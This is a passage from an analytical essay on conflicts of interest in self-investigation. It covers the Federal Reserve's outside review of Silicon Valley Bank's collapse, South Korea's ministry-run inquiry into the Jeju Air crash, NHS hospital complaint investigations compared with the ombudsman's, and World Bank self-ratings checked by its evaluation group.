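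Critics mostly objected to Starling's connections. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren, its senior Democrat, and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Quarles had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision that April, which attributed the bank failures of 2023 largely to governance and culture. The senators called the review "a partisan sham" and asked Bowman to end it. They also asked whether Starling was trying to sell the Fed software or other services, which was a reasonable question because the firm might want more work from the Fed.

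There were connections on both sides. Starling's advisers included Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, and in May 2023 Starling Insights' *Could the Fed Have Avoided SVB's Collapse?*, published on the firm's own website, had relayed reports of a change to "much lighter supervision". Scott told American Banker that the work was about "facts, not politics". Klein supported an outside review. Dennis Kelleher, who runs Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, answered that Bowman had "already said in speeches what this report is going to say".

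In a second letter in July, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked the Fed's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, to investigate the contract. Citing Politico, she wrote that the Fed had extended it from July to October, and that Starling now wanted until January 2027 because it was having trouble reaching former officials and obtaining documents. Starling also reportedly wanted the Fed to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it about the report. If Starling needs the Fed's help to answer to Congress, it is not very independent of the Fed, even if its work is honest.

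Warren's letters overstated the inspector general's findings on one point. She wrote that both the Fed and its inspector general had found the tailoring rule to be a key cause of the failure. The inspector general's staff listed the change in the law and the rule together as one of four reasons why examiners had not adapted to SVB's growth, and did not include either in their account of why the bank failed.

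### What Starling found

Bowman announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026. Starling concluded that "a culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Fed's supervisors had contributed to the collapse, and that deregulation had not (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). Bowman said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse (*Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure*, 2026). In October she gave the period as nine months or more (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*).

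Much of this was already public. In June 2022, nine months before the failure, the surveillance staff issued the warning that the inspector general described in 2023. Campbell (2026) explained in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary findings were an assessment of the three earlier government reviews. Starling also released an interim report based on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed. The extracts in McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* mostly concern the bank. One examiner recalled that a whole area of risk at SVB "might've been one person".

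Starling and Barr's team agree that supervisors were too cautious. Barr's team attributed this to pressure from leadership after 2018, while Starling attributed it to the Fed's own habits.

One episode shows how hard it is to separate Barr's explanation from Starling's. In early 2021 examiners told SVB that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its weak information technology, then dropped it. According to Barr's team, staff felt that policymakers would not pursue the action. The inspector general's staff gave a more bureaucratic account, in which the examiners learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review the action, discussed with Washington whether the problems justified a downgrade, consulted the state regulator and decided to keep monitoring instead. The accounts could both be true, though the first supports Barr's explanation and the second fits Starling's rather well.

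Other evidence also suggests that the problem long predates Quarles. Barr's team noted that many of the faults echoed earlier reviews of Fed supervision, and GAO had raised concerns about slow escalation since at least 2011. But staff repeatedly described a change in expectations under Quarles, and supervisors who were already cautious would presumably become more so when leaders demanded more proof. Starling's initial findings give no strong reason to rule out deregulation as a factor.

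There is also some support for Bowman's own diagnosis that the Fed took its "eye off the ball", distracted by matters that were not material financial risks. The inspector general's staff found that the large-bank team concentrated on risk management processes and paid too little attention to SVB's mounting losses. But they also found that, before 2021, examiners had been so reassured by SVB's good financial results that they kept rating it satisfactory despite its poor risk management. A supervisor who looked only at the financial figures in 2020 would have thought the bank was very healthy.

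### A successor's conflict of interest

New leaders can be well placed to order a review of old failures because they have less to hide and can open files that their predecessors would rather keep closed. TEPCO's franker account of Fukushima also came after its management changed. But a successor may also have an interest in blaming the old policy, having campaigned against it, or in defending it, having helped to make it.

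Bowman had both interests, since she opposed the approach to supervision under Barr and had voted for the tailoring rule. Starling's conclusions suit her on both counts, so they deserve less weight than the same conclusions from someone with no stake. A finding that the tailoring rule contributed to SVB's failure would have been far more persuasive coming from a firm she had hired. Barr's review has the same weakness in the other direction, though his staff at least published the evidence behind their conclusion about policy. As of June 2026, Bowman had not committed to releasing Starling's full report or even its main findings.

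The conflict of interest exists even if Starling wrote what it believed. Bowman's division chose the firm and wrote the terms, and she had made her view clear. A firm with a different theory of bank failures might have reached other conclusions just as sincerely. Someone who had no vote in 2019 could have commissioned the work instead. For example, Congress could have asked GAO to do it and given it the time and working papers it had lacked in April 2023.

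Bowman has begun to act on the findings. The day they were released, she said they supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). By 30 November she was citing the review in testimony on restructuring the Fed's supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

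The two vice chairs also share a conflict of interest unrelated to the tailoring rule. On 14 February 2023 staff gave the Board of Governors a presentation on rising interest rates that used SVB as an example of a bank in difficulty, with unrealised losses equal to 110% of its capital. Barr and Bowman were both governors at the time, so neither was well placed to commission an inquiry into what the governors did in the 24 days between the presentation and SVB's failure.

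## Jeju Air: a transport ministry investigates a crash at an airport it oversees

South Korean police have accused seven transport ministry officials of publishing false statements when the ministry briefed reporters after the Jeju Air crash, which killed 179 people. The ministry owned and regulated the airport, and the crash investigators were part of the same ministry.

### The crash and the embankment

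Jeju Air flight 2216 was approaching Muan, in south-western South Korea, on the morning of 29 December 2024 when birds struck both engines. The pilots declared an emergency and broke off the landing. A few minutes later they came back from the other direction with the landing gear still up. The Boeing 737 touched down on its belly 1,200 metres along a runway that construction work had shortened to 2,500 metres. It slid off the end at high speed, hit an embankment about 250 metres beyond the runway and exploded. Of the 181 people aboard, only two cabin crew in the tail survived.

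The embankment held the *localizer*, a row of antennas beyond the end of a runway that sends a radio signal to keep landing aircraft lined up with the runway. The ground at Muan slopes, so the builders raised the antennas to runway level on concrete supports inside a mound of earth. The structure was about four metres high. It dated from the airport's opening in 2007, and a 2023 renovation added a concrete slab on top.

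An aircraft that overruns a runway may well reach the localizer, so good practice is to mount the antennas on *frangible* supports, which break on impact. Seoul's two main airports, Incheon and Gimpo, use such supports. Before the crash, Muan's operator, Korea Airports Corporation, had noted in the airport's May 2024 operating manual that the structure was too close to the runway and recommended a review of its location.

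### A board inside the ministry

The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board, part of the transport ministry, led the investigation with help from the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing. Its chairman, Chang Man-hee, had once run the ministry's air traffic division. One of its standing members, Joo Jong-wan, was still the ministry's head of aviation policy, so he would have had to judge an airport his own ministry oversaw.

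On 4 January 2025, the victims' families called the inquiry a "self-investigation" and demanded that ministry officials leave the board or that a separate body take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Disaster Bereaved Families "MOLIT Should Be Excluded"*. Transport minister Park Sang-woo answered that the board's independence was guaranteed because he did not directly command it.

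Park changed his position three days later. On 7 January he announced that Chang had offered to resign and that Joo would take no further part in the board's work. Asia Business Daily's *Investigation of Muan Airport Disaster 'Excluding Ministry of Land Officials'* reported that he also promised to change the law on the board's structure and membership. The government said it wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Bernama's *South Korea Excludes Former, Current Gov Officials from Jeju Air Crash Probe* (2025).

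Park's original argument had some merit, because he claimed the board had functional independence and the families were complaining about its lack of organisational independence. But the board didn't have much functional independence either, since it needed the ministry's money to test the ministry's embankment. It had no budget of its own, so the ministry had to commission the study of what the embankment had done to the aircraft, as the journalist Kim (2025) explained in *The 12/29 Passenger Plane Disaster*.

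Kim had also asked Jeju Air whether it would run its own simulation. The airline said people would probably dismiss that as a self-investigation too.

In March 2025 a university president, Kwon Jin-hoe, became chairman of the investigation board for a three-year term, according to Asia Business Daily's *Directing Accident Cause Investigations*. An academic with a post to return to has less to fear from the ministry than a former official might, but the board still belonged to the ministry.

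### The pilots and the embankment

In July 2025 the board planned to announce its interim findings. Investigators had concluded that both engines hit birds and that the pilots then turned off the less damaged one, according to the Associated Press story *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (95.5 WSB, 2026). The board withdrew the announcement after the families protested, but the Korean media had already reported the main point.

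That August, the families objected that the board was presenting one factor as if it were the whole explanation, in a statement covered by Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Disaster Bereaved Families*. They also argued that nobody had confirmed that the crew deliberately cut the right engine's power supply, because a spring-loaded switch returns to its original position after someone moves it. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, so investigators presumably had to rely more on this kind of evidence. The families wanted the board to release the original recordings and data.

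A finding of pilot error would have been convenient for the ministry, since a report that stopped at the crew's mistake would leave out the embankment. But the critics had interests too. The pilots' union at Jeju Air, which also objected, exists to defend pilots. The families sued Boeing in an American court that October over failures in the landing equipment, and crew error could weaken their case. These interests don't show whether the pilots shut down the wrong engine. The objections were good reasons to publish the data but did not refute the finding.

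The damaged flight data recorder went to Washington for analysis in January 2025. This offers some reassurance, because the American investigators could have noticed if the board had misreported the data.

In January 2026 the broadcaster SBS and the *New York Times* obtained and reported on the study of the embankment, which the government had not released despite the families' requests. Outside researchers had used computer simulations of the crash and concluded that every passenger would have survived if the localizer and its supports had been absent or designed to break on impact. They also found that the slab added in 2023 made little difference, which puts the fault in the original design rather than the renovation.

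Experts had disagreed about the embankment since the first days after the crash. David Learmount, an aviation safety specialist, said that a hard structure should never have been there. Geoffrey Thomas, who edits an aviation website, thought the aircraft might have hit a road or a ditch beyond the embankment with much the same result. The simulations are strong evidence against Thomas's view, although they depend on assumptions about how far the aircraft would have slid and what it would have hit.

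The ministry commissioned this research, and the conclusion was very damaging to it, so the conflict of interest does not seem to have affected the researchers' analysis. The failure was in publication. The evidence that the conflict affected publication is also mixed, because the programme for a public hearing on 4 December 2025 included the simulation. Kim noted that the hearing did not take place. It isn't clear that anybody meant to suppress the report, but the families learned from journalists what the government could have told them.

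The two findings are also compatible. If the pilots shut down the wrong engine, that may explain why the aircraft landed in such a bad state. The concrete embankment would still explain why a landing that passengers could have survived killed nearly everyone. A good report would include both the crew's action as an immediate cause and the embankment as a systemic one.

### Parliament and the police

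On 22 December 2025 the National Assembly voted to hold its own inquiry, conducted by 18 of its members. According to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean parliament passes bill to launch probe* (2025), the inquiry would cover whether government agencies had tried to conceal or play down findings. The board could not easily have examined this while it was one of those agencies.

Police had searched the board's offices six days earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure* explained that the provincial police obtained a warrant because the law kept the board's work separate from criminal investigations and let it hand over internal documents only voluntarily. None of the board's officials was a suspect at that point.

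A pilot or an airport engineer who has seen police carry files out of the board's offices may say less to investigators after the next accident. But the board's problem was its lack of independence from the ministry, not from the police, and a warrant was one of the few ways for anyone outside the ministry to see what the board had.

A special national police team took over the case in January 2026 and searched the ministry on 13 March, according to Reuters (2026). Lawmakers and families had alleged at a parliamentary inquiry that the ministry had played down or concealed the cause of the crash, and the police examined the ministry's press statements while checking that allegation.

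### The statements of 30 and 31 December

The day after the crash, the ministry sent reporters a statement that the Muan localizer complied with the relevant regulations, and it sent a second one the next day. Financial News' *Police refer seven Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport officials* (2026) reported that the statements went to 479 journalists.

After these statements, the board's investigators could not find that the embankment broke the rules without publicly contradicting their own ministry.

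On 25 August 2026, almost twenty months later, the police referred seven ministry officials to prosecutors and asked for indictments for falsifying official documents. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The police had concluded that the localizer broke both domestic and international standards, and they allege that the officials knew this and chose which rules to quote:

- The first statement omitted the rule that navigation equipment of this type must have a frangible design and stand on frangible supports.
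- The second cited other provisions but omitted a rule on equipment within 240 metres of the end of the landing strip, the prepared ground that surrounds a runway and continues a little beyond it.

The embankment was well within that distance, and within the 300 metres from the end of the runway for which ICAO sets standards on collision risk. Han Dong-hoon, who leads the police team, said the standards required a frangible structure both inside and outside the runway end safety area, the ground that airports keep clear for aircraft that overrun. He rejected the localizer's position outside that area as a defence.

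The police rely mainly on what happened inside the ministry to show that the officials knew. Reporters had brought up the rules before the first statement, and officials reviewed them at an internal meeting. A witness told police that someone at the meeting made the same point as Han, that the localizer should be frangible even outside the safety area. The police also have a ministry document from about 6 January 2025, which went to Korea Airports Corporation. In it, the ministry planned to examine whether the concrete had been unavoidable and, if it could find no justification, to admit the illegality "at an appropriate time".

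The police case has gaps, according to 임 (2026) in *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치*, a report for the Korean broadcaster KNN. Four of the seven officials drafted or reviewed the statements, and three supervised the work. Someone at a meeting of the ministry's accident headquarters had urged caution about releasing anything because the localizer might not comply, but the final text did not reflect that advice. However, the police found no text message or recording in which anyone ordered a rule left out, and they did not confirm that the minister or vice-ministers gave instructions or took part. They inferred an organised cover-up from the omissions and the ministry's failure to correct the statements afterwards.

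No court has tested these accusations. The ministry declined to comment, according to 95.5 WSB. The charge depends on what the officials believed on 30 and 31 December, and someone working through several overlapping sets of rules the day after a disaster could make an honest mistake. The testimony about the meetings is the best evidence that they did not. The 6 January document is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because it came a week later and the ministry apparently still hoped to find a justification. It is more damaging about the ministry's later conduct, because by then officials knew their assurance might be false and were discussing when to say so.

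Even if a court acquits all seven, the ministry still vouched for its own airport within two days, before its investigators could have examined the question properly. The ministry was much quicker to address the danger than to correct the record. On 22 January 2025 the government announced that it would replace concrete localizer structures at seven airports, including Muan. The FAA behaved similarly after the Washington collision.

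### What a criminal inquiry can check

The police obtained evidence that a safety board would have struggled to get, especially from its own ministry, much as prosecutors did after Fukushima.

But the police were looking for crimes, which is a narrower task than explaining an accident. The August referral concerned press statements, and a conviction would not explain why the landing gear stayed up. The larger investigation, into professional negligence, was still under way and was waiting for the investigation board's findings on the technical questions. So the police could check the ministry's account of the rules independently, but on the engines and the landing they depended on the same investigators as everybody else. In all, the police had formally named 74 people as suspects over the disaster. In August Han expected the main police work to last until October at the earliest and possibly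 until the end of the year.

The families welcomed the referral, but as only one part of the case. They asked the police for updates on possible aircraft defects, Jeju Air's maintenance and operations, and mistakes by the pilots. They had objected to hearing about pilot error on its own, but had evidently not ruled it out.

### Wreckage left at the site

The board's clearest failure was in recovering victims' remains, which had little to do with the runway rules. Officials ended the search of the crash site on 5 January 2025. More than a year later, the ministry and the board re-examined the wreckage and found more human remains, and a full search of the site began in April 2026.

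*제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습* (이, 2026) reports that by mid-September searchers had found 1,709 fragments they took to be human remains, 906 personal belongings and almost 1.7 tonnes of aircraft wreckage. DNA tests matched about 1,200 of the fragments to 141 victims. In October, searchers dug around the embankment for four more days and found another 62 kilograms of wreckage.

Government inspectors had already concluded that officials mishandled the early recovery of remains. The inspectors named the ministry and the board among those responsible, and the government said it would discipline 12 officials (양, 2026, *정부 "12·29 여객기 참사 부실 수습 등 책임 있는 공직자 12명 문책"*).

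For the families this was above all about the dead, but it also meant that the board had reached its interim conclusions while more than a tonne and a half of the aircraft still lay on or under the ground. Nobody has shown that any of the new wreckage is relevant to the engines. A fully independent board could have searched just as badly, so a conflict of interest is not needed to explain the failure. But the failure gave the families good grounds to doubt that the board's work was thorough, which makes their demand for the original data much more reasonable.

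There is documentary evidence that ministry officials knowingly misstated the rules, though it has not yet been tested in court. There is no comparable evidence that the board distorted its finding about the pilots to suit the ministry, but the board has not published enough for outsiders to judge that finding.

### The board under the Prime Minister

Within weeks of the crash, a January 2025 bill proposed moving the board out of the ministry. It would have put the board under the Prime Minister's office and let the president appoint its chair, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Wonyi*. A reform bill did not get through a subcommittee until December 2025. At the first anniversary of the crash, the Assembly's speaker said that bill was close to a final vote, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee vows all-out investigation*.

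By July 2026 the board had moved under the Prime Minister. On 20 July it announced that Choi Ki-young, an aerospace professor at Inha University, had become chairman for three years from 17 July. According to 정 (2026), in *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*, the board has up to 11 members: a part-time chair, two full-time members and eight part-time members. Three new part-time members joined with Choi. They were Kim In-gyu, who runs the flight training centre at Korea Aerospace University, Jung Yoon-sik, an emeritus professor at Catholic Kwandong University, and Eom Gi-yeong, a railway researcher.

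Choi and Kim In-gyu had both commented on the crash in the press soon after it happened. Choi said that the wing flaps and a thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, did not seem to have worked. Kim In-gyu doubted that a bird strike alone could explain the failure of all the landing gear. Reporters would naturally call people like them, and their remarks were cautious, much milder than the views some members of Japan's parliamentary commission held before joining it. Still, both men now have to assess questions they have already commented on publicly.

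The reform probably delayed the investigation by several months. The bill ended the terms of all existing board members, including Kwon, whose term should have run until March 2028. Kim supported the change but had warned of this delay the previous December. By late August 2026, well past ICAO's twelve-month target, the board had not announced a formal cause. Choi promised to speed up the work.

The Prime Minister still has some conflict of interest, because the transport minister serves in the same government, which a harsh report could embarrass. But the conflict is much smaller than before, because the Prime Minister's office did not build the embankment or tell reporters that the embankment was legal. The inspectors who blamed the ministry and the board for the mishandled remains also came from the Prime Minister's side of government, which is mildly encouraging.

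The ministry still has its other conflict of interest, because it regulates airports that it owns. Kim wanted a separate aviation authority and claimed that 33 of the 36 countries on ICAO's Council have an independent one. That count must include the United States, whose FAA is part of the transport department, so it must define "independent" loosely. In November 2026 the government announced a dedicated airport safety unit, according to 이데일리's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026), but put it inside the ministry.

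A wider reform, the Basic Act on Life Safety, may go further. The National Assembly passed it in May 2026 by 188 votes to none, with three abstentions. Families of the victims of the *Sewol* ferry disaster had sought the act for years. According to Asia Business Daily's *12 Years After Sewol*, it lays the foundation for an independent investigation agency.

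## English hospitals and World Bank projects: the same events assessed twice

Much of the public record on Silicon Valley Bank and the Jeju Air crash exists because people distrusted the first investigation. Self-investigations that get the right answer don't lead to parliamentary inquiries. A collection of scandals can therefore show that agencies sometimes protect themselves, but not how often, because it leaves out the reports that nobody disputed.

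If outside investigators find failings in half of their cases and hospitals find them in a tenth of theirs, the outsiders may be getting worse cases. Comparing two assessments of the same event avoids this problem, and it counts agreements as well as disagreements. English hospitals and the World Bank each provide a set of these paired assessments. Readers still need to know why each event was assessed a second time and whether the second assessor was competent.

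### Complaints about serious harm

A patient or family who alleges harm in England's National Health Service (NHS) normally complains first to the hospital, which investigates itself. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which is separate from the NHS and is the last stage of the complaints system. The ombudsman compared the two stages in *A review into the quality of NHS complaints investigations*, published in December 2015.

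The ombudsman's staff started with 288 cases they had investigated in 2014 and picked the 150 that concerned serious avoidable harm or death at acute trusts, the NHS organisations that run general hospitals. They included cases whether or not they had upheld the complaint. According to an earlier notice about the same work, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds variation in quality of NHS investigations*, they had upheld 88 of the 150 at least partly, rejected 61 and discontinued one. The notice gives the starting pool as 333 cases, so staff evidently sorted the complaints differently for the two documents.

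Investigators went back through each file and answered a list of questions about the hospital's own investigation. The percentages they published have very different denominators:

| Published figure | What it measures | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hospital investigations that were not adequate to find out what happened | About 60 of 150 |
| 73% | Cases where the ombudsman found a failing and the hospital had found none | 38 of 52 |
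| 36% | Cases where the hospital found a failing but not the reason for it | 5 of 14 |
| 71% | Serious incidents that the hospital did not treat as such | 20 of 28 |
| 91% | Complaints managers who thought their trust could find out why care went wrong | About 95 of 104 survey replies |

Hospitals found failings related to avoidable harm in 14 cases, and the ombudsman found them in 52. If the ombudsman agreed with the hospitals about all 14, the hospitals missed 38 of the 52, which matches the published 73%. Any disagreement about the 14 would make the percentage higher, so the published figure implies that there was none.

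This denominator is easy to overlook. The announcement of the review, as relayed in the European Ombudsman's *Devastated families left without answers* (2015), began with "Nearly three quarters of hospital investigations", which sounds like a share of all 150. The 38 missed failings were a quarter of the investigations. In another 98 cases neither the hospital nor the ombudsman found a failing of this kind, and in 14 both did, so the two agreed in 112 of the 150 cases.

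Even so, a hospital's clean report was very weak evidence that there had been no failing. The ombudsman found a failing in 35% of all the cases, and in 28% of those where the hospital had found none. A clean report therefore multiplied the odds of a failing by 0.73, almost the same as the 0.71 in the invented example of the aviation authority. A hospital's admission of a failing was much stronger evidence, because the ombudsman confirmed every one.

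The 40% of investigations that were inadequate did not all miss a failing, because a hospital can investigate poorly and still reach the right answer. About 60 investigations were inadequate and only 38 missed a failing, so at least 22 of the inadequate ones missed nothing that the ombudsman later found.

### Who goes to the ombudsman

People go to the ombudsman because the hospital's answer did not satisfy them. Families often don't go if the hospital admitted its mistake and explained it, so the sample is missing many of the hospitals' honest answers.

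Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose hospitals commit 1,000 serious failings, admit 700 and miss 300. Suppose also that 5% of the families who received an admission still go to the ombudsman, compared with 30% of the families whose hospital denied any failing. The ombudsman then sees 35 admitted failings and 90 missed ones. Hospitals missed 72% of the failings the ombudsman sees, but only 30% of all failings.

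The 150 cases were not typical even of the ombudsman's own work. It upheld 59% of them at least partly, compared with about 37% of all the complaints it investigates, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman report highlights devastating impact*. The cases may also leave out some failings, because a family that believes a false reassurance has no reason to take its complaint further. Hospitals probably missed well below 73% of failings across all complaints, but nobody can calculate the share from these cases.

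Selection doesn't explain away the 38 cases themselves, though. In each case, a family had told the hospital that they suspected serious harm, and the hospital investigated and reported no such failing.

### Colleagues, or just poor investigators?

In one of the ombudsman's cases, a one-day-old baby needed a blood transfusion for severe jaundice. Staff took out far more blood than they put in, which left the baby with permanent brain damage. The hospital opened a serious incident investigation but gave it to a close colleague of the paediatrician in charge that day, a clear conflict of interest. The investigation relied on the notes, without interviews or written statements from the clinical staff. The parents waited three years for a proper explanation.

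In another case, a couple thought their baby's shoulders had become stuck during birth, but the hospital told them this had not happened. After they paid £250 for an independent clinical review, the hospital accepted that the shoulders had become stuck and that the midwives' care had been at fault.

But the statistics support independence less than these stories do. About half of the 150 hospital investigations included an independent clinical review, and the adequate investigations were no more likely to include one than the inadequate ones. This was a fairly weak test of independence, since "independent" meant only that the reviewer had not been involved in the patient's care, so a doctor from the same department could qualify. Interviews and written statements were also no more common in the adequate investigations, which suggests that the people assessing the investigations judged how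 well investigators used their evidence as well as which steps they took.

The ombudsman's staff also visited six trusts. They heard that some clinicians were unwilling to review their colleagues' work, and that complaints staff found it hard to challenge clinical opinions. Many investigators, they were told, had little training and had to fit investigations around their normal jobs. Investigators without enough training or time could miss a failing even in a hospital where nobody had anything to hide. None of the complaints managers who answered the survey thought their process needed "a lot of improvements", so they seem not to have noticed much of this.

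The comparison generously assumes that the ombudsman was right. Its investigators could see its own verdict when they judged the hospital's work, and an investigation looks worse once the reader knows what it missed. According to Wired-Gov's *The Patients Association launches report on patients' poor experiences* (2017), the association's helpline received nearly 300 calls in six months from people concerned about how the ombudsman was handling their cases. National Health Executive reported that Rob Webster of the NHS Confederation, which represents NHS organisations, replied in the hospitals' defence that the care regulator's review of complaints in 2014 had found more good practice than poor.

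### The national safety investigator

When the ombudsman's review came out, the government was planning a national patient safety investigation service. The ombudsman wanted the new service to train local investigators and show them what a good investigation looks like, which would leave most investigations with the hospitals.

England's national investigator is now the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which looks for systemic causes and does not assign blame. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, it follows the model of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates plane crashes. HSSIB says it must not share evidence from its investigations with outsiders, and nobody can use that evidence in regulatory or legal proceedings. As in aviation, the aim is to let witnesses speak freely.

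The government now intends to abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals and can take them to court over unsafe care. Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) traces the plan to a 2025 review of patient safety by Penny Dash. The government's *Health Bill summary fact sheet* gives the purpose as improving outcomes and making sure that learning leads to action. This has some merit, because a regulator can enforce a change that an investigator can only recommend. The government's patient safety fact sheet, *Health Bill*, also promises that staff will still be able to speak candidly and that the investigators will keep their powers to enter premises and demand documents. The same bill would give the CQC five years instead of three to bring proceedings against a hospital.

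MPs from several parties objected when they debated the bill on 1 June 2026. Sir Bernard Jenkin called the plan a "dreadful mistake", according to Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch and also opposes the transfer. Patient Safety Learning recorded that other MPs pointed to the conflict between enforcing rules and investigating, and argued that the investigator must look independent as well as be independent.

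Even the CQC, which would gain the new powers, warned that it might end up arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. Pulse Today's *Health Bill could force CQC to take itself to court* reported that the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt made the same point to MPs. Presumably the CQC's regulatory staff might want evidence that its own investigators had promised to protect. Pye's (2026) *Moving NHS safety body into CQC could have 'chilling effect' for whistleblowers* reported that the CQC and health experts also told a parliamentary committee that the merger could have a "chilling effect" on staff who raise concerns.

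HSSIB has not fought the move but has asked for conditions. In a statement on 13 May, HSSIB (2026) described its future as a "discrete unit" of the CQC and said that investigation must stay separate from regulation. On 7 July a House of Commons committee debated clause 59, which abolishes HSSIB. The proposals before the committee, published in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, included an amendment to keep oversight of the investigations operationally independent of the CQC. Another would have required the health secretary to fund the investigations adequately. HSSIB expects the transition to take a few years.

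The amendment would protect functional independence and be well worth having, but the CQC's investigators would still sometimes have to judge the CQC's own inspections.

### How the World Bank rates its projects twice

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and irrigation. When a project ends, the staff responsible write a completion report and rate the outcome from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). The Independent Evaluation Group, a unit within the Bank overseen by a committee of the Bank's board, then rates the project again on the same criteria. It reviews every completion report and finished 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025).

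Every World Bank project is due a second rating, whether or not anyone is dissatisfied. The Bank's data still have a milder selection problem. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023) acknowledges that teams tend to finish their reports sooner when a project has gone well, which makes early figures for any year look too good.

The Bank calls the difference between the two outcome ratings the *disconnect*, and its size depends on how it is measured. Suppose staff rate ten projects and give four of them a 5, five a 4 and one a 3. The evaluators then lower one project from 5 to 4 and another from 4 to 3. The average falls by 0.2 points, from 4.3 to 4.1, and 20% of the ratings change. The Bank usually counts a project as successful if it scores at least 4, so only the second downgrade affects the success rate, which drops by 10 percentage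 points, from 90% to 80%.

The two ratings differed for 18% of projects that closed in the 2019 financial year and 15% of those that closed in 2020, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021). The evaluators had by then reviewed 194 of the 2020 projects, so the ratings probably differed for about 29 of them. The percentages do not show how many of these differences moved a project across the pass mark.

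The success rate on the evaluators' own ratings rose from 79% to 88% between those two years. The evaluators considered whether they had become more lenient during the pandemic and decided that they had not, partly because the disconnect had hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the disconnect would also have stayed the same if staff and evaluators had become more lenient by the same amount. The evaluators' average rating has since levelled off at 4.3, up from 3.8 in 2013, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024), but the evaluators' ratings alone can't show whether the disconnect has grown or shrunk.

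### Why a small gap is not very reassuring

The evaluators mostly work from the report they are checking. They read it at their desks, interview the project team's last leader and decide on a rating. If the team leaves a failed pumping station out of the report and the leader doesn't mention it, the evaluators may well never hear of it. The ombudsman's staff at least had a family telling them what the hospital had missed.

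Bank staff also know that the second rating is coming. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group interviewed managers and staff for *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a study of how the Bank evaluates itself, and found that some teams presented evidence selectively to defend their ratings. Managers wanted fewer downgrades, so they sometimes told authors to propose a lower rating than the team thought right, which narrows the gap between the two ratings without making anyone more candid. One employee said that team leaders were "not fully candid" for fear of how the evaluators would use their words.

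The evaluators were assessing a system that included their own work, so they had some interest in concluding that it was useful. They concluded that their checks kept reporting honest, and pointed out that staff rated 92% of the Bank's knowledge products, which nobody checked, as satisfactorily achieving their objectives. The high figure suggests that the checks matter, although a study may be easier to complete than an irrigation scheme. But the evaluators also reported that their ratings discouraged candour, and this finding is more persuasive because it counts against them.

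The gap is much larger for another pair of ratings. Staff rate the monitoring of a project's results while the project is running, and the evaluators rate it again after the project ends. The two ratings differed for about 60% of projects that closed between 2007 and 2018, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020). The evaluators suggested that staff may be too optimistic during a project. But the evaluators also knew how the project had turned out, so optimism may not explain the whole difference.

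A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. The evaluators mark projects down when there is too little evidence of success. A new road might halve the journey to market, but if nobody measured travel times beforehand, the team can't prove it and the project gets a lower rating. One country manager thought the ratings were often "too negative" for reasons like this. Shared criteria can also make both assessors too generous. A project that only set out to build schools can score well without evidence that pupils learned more.

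Some projects already get a better check, a full evaluation whose rating replaces the one from the desk review. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group publishes the project ratings for download on its *IEG Data* page. Comparing desk reviews with later full evaluations would show how often the desk reviewers were wrong, though the same group writes both.

The Bank's board has also had outsiders review its evaluators. The panel of three found that the evaluation system did not achieve accountability and learning at the same time, although its designers had assumed it would, and that learning needed its own resources (World Bank, 2022). Two of the three had previously served at the Bank, one on its board and the other on its senior staff, which gave them useful knowledge but made them somewhat less external.

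The gap between the hospitals' 73% and the Bank's 15% is not good evidence that Bank staff are far more honest, because the figures cover different kinds of cases. The hospital figure includes only complaints where the ombudsman found a failing, all from people who had already rejected the hospital's answer. The Bank figure covers every project reviewed, most of which had gone reasonably well, and the evaluators had much less chance of finding something new. Bank staff also expect a check on every project, while a hospital can expect most complaints to go no further.

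In both sets of assessments, insiders and outsiders also differed in training, time, evidence and hindsight, so the gap between their findings may partly reflect those differences as well as the conflict of interest. To isolate the effect of the conflict, researchers need to randomize who appoints and pays the assessor and keep everything else the same, as they have done with auditors.

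## Experiments with auditors: what changes when the conflict is removed

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. They also had a second team repeat some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports.

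### How factories bought their audits

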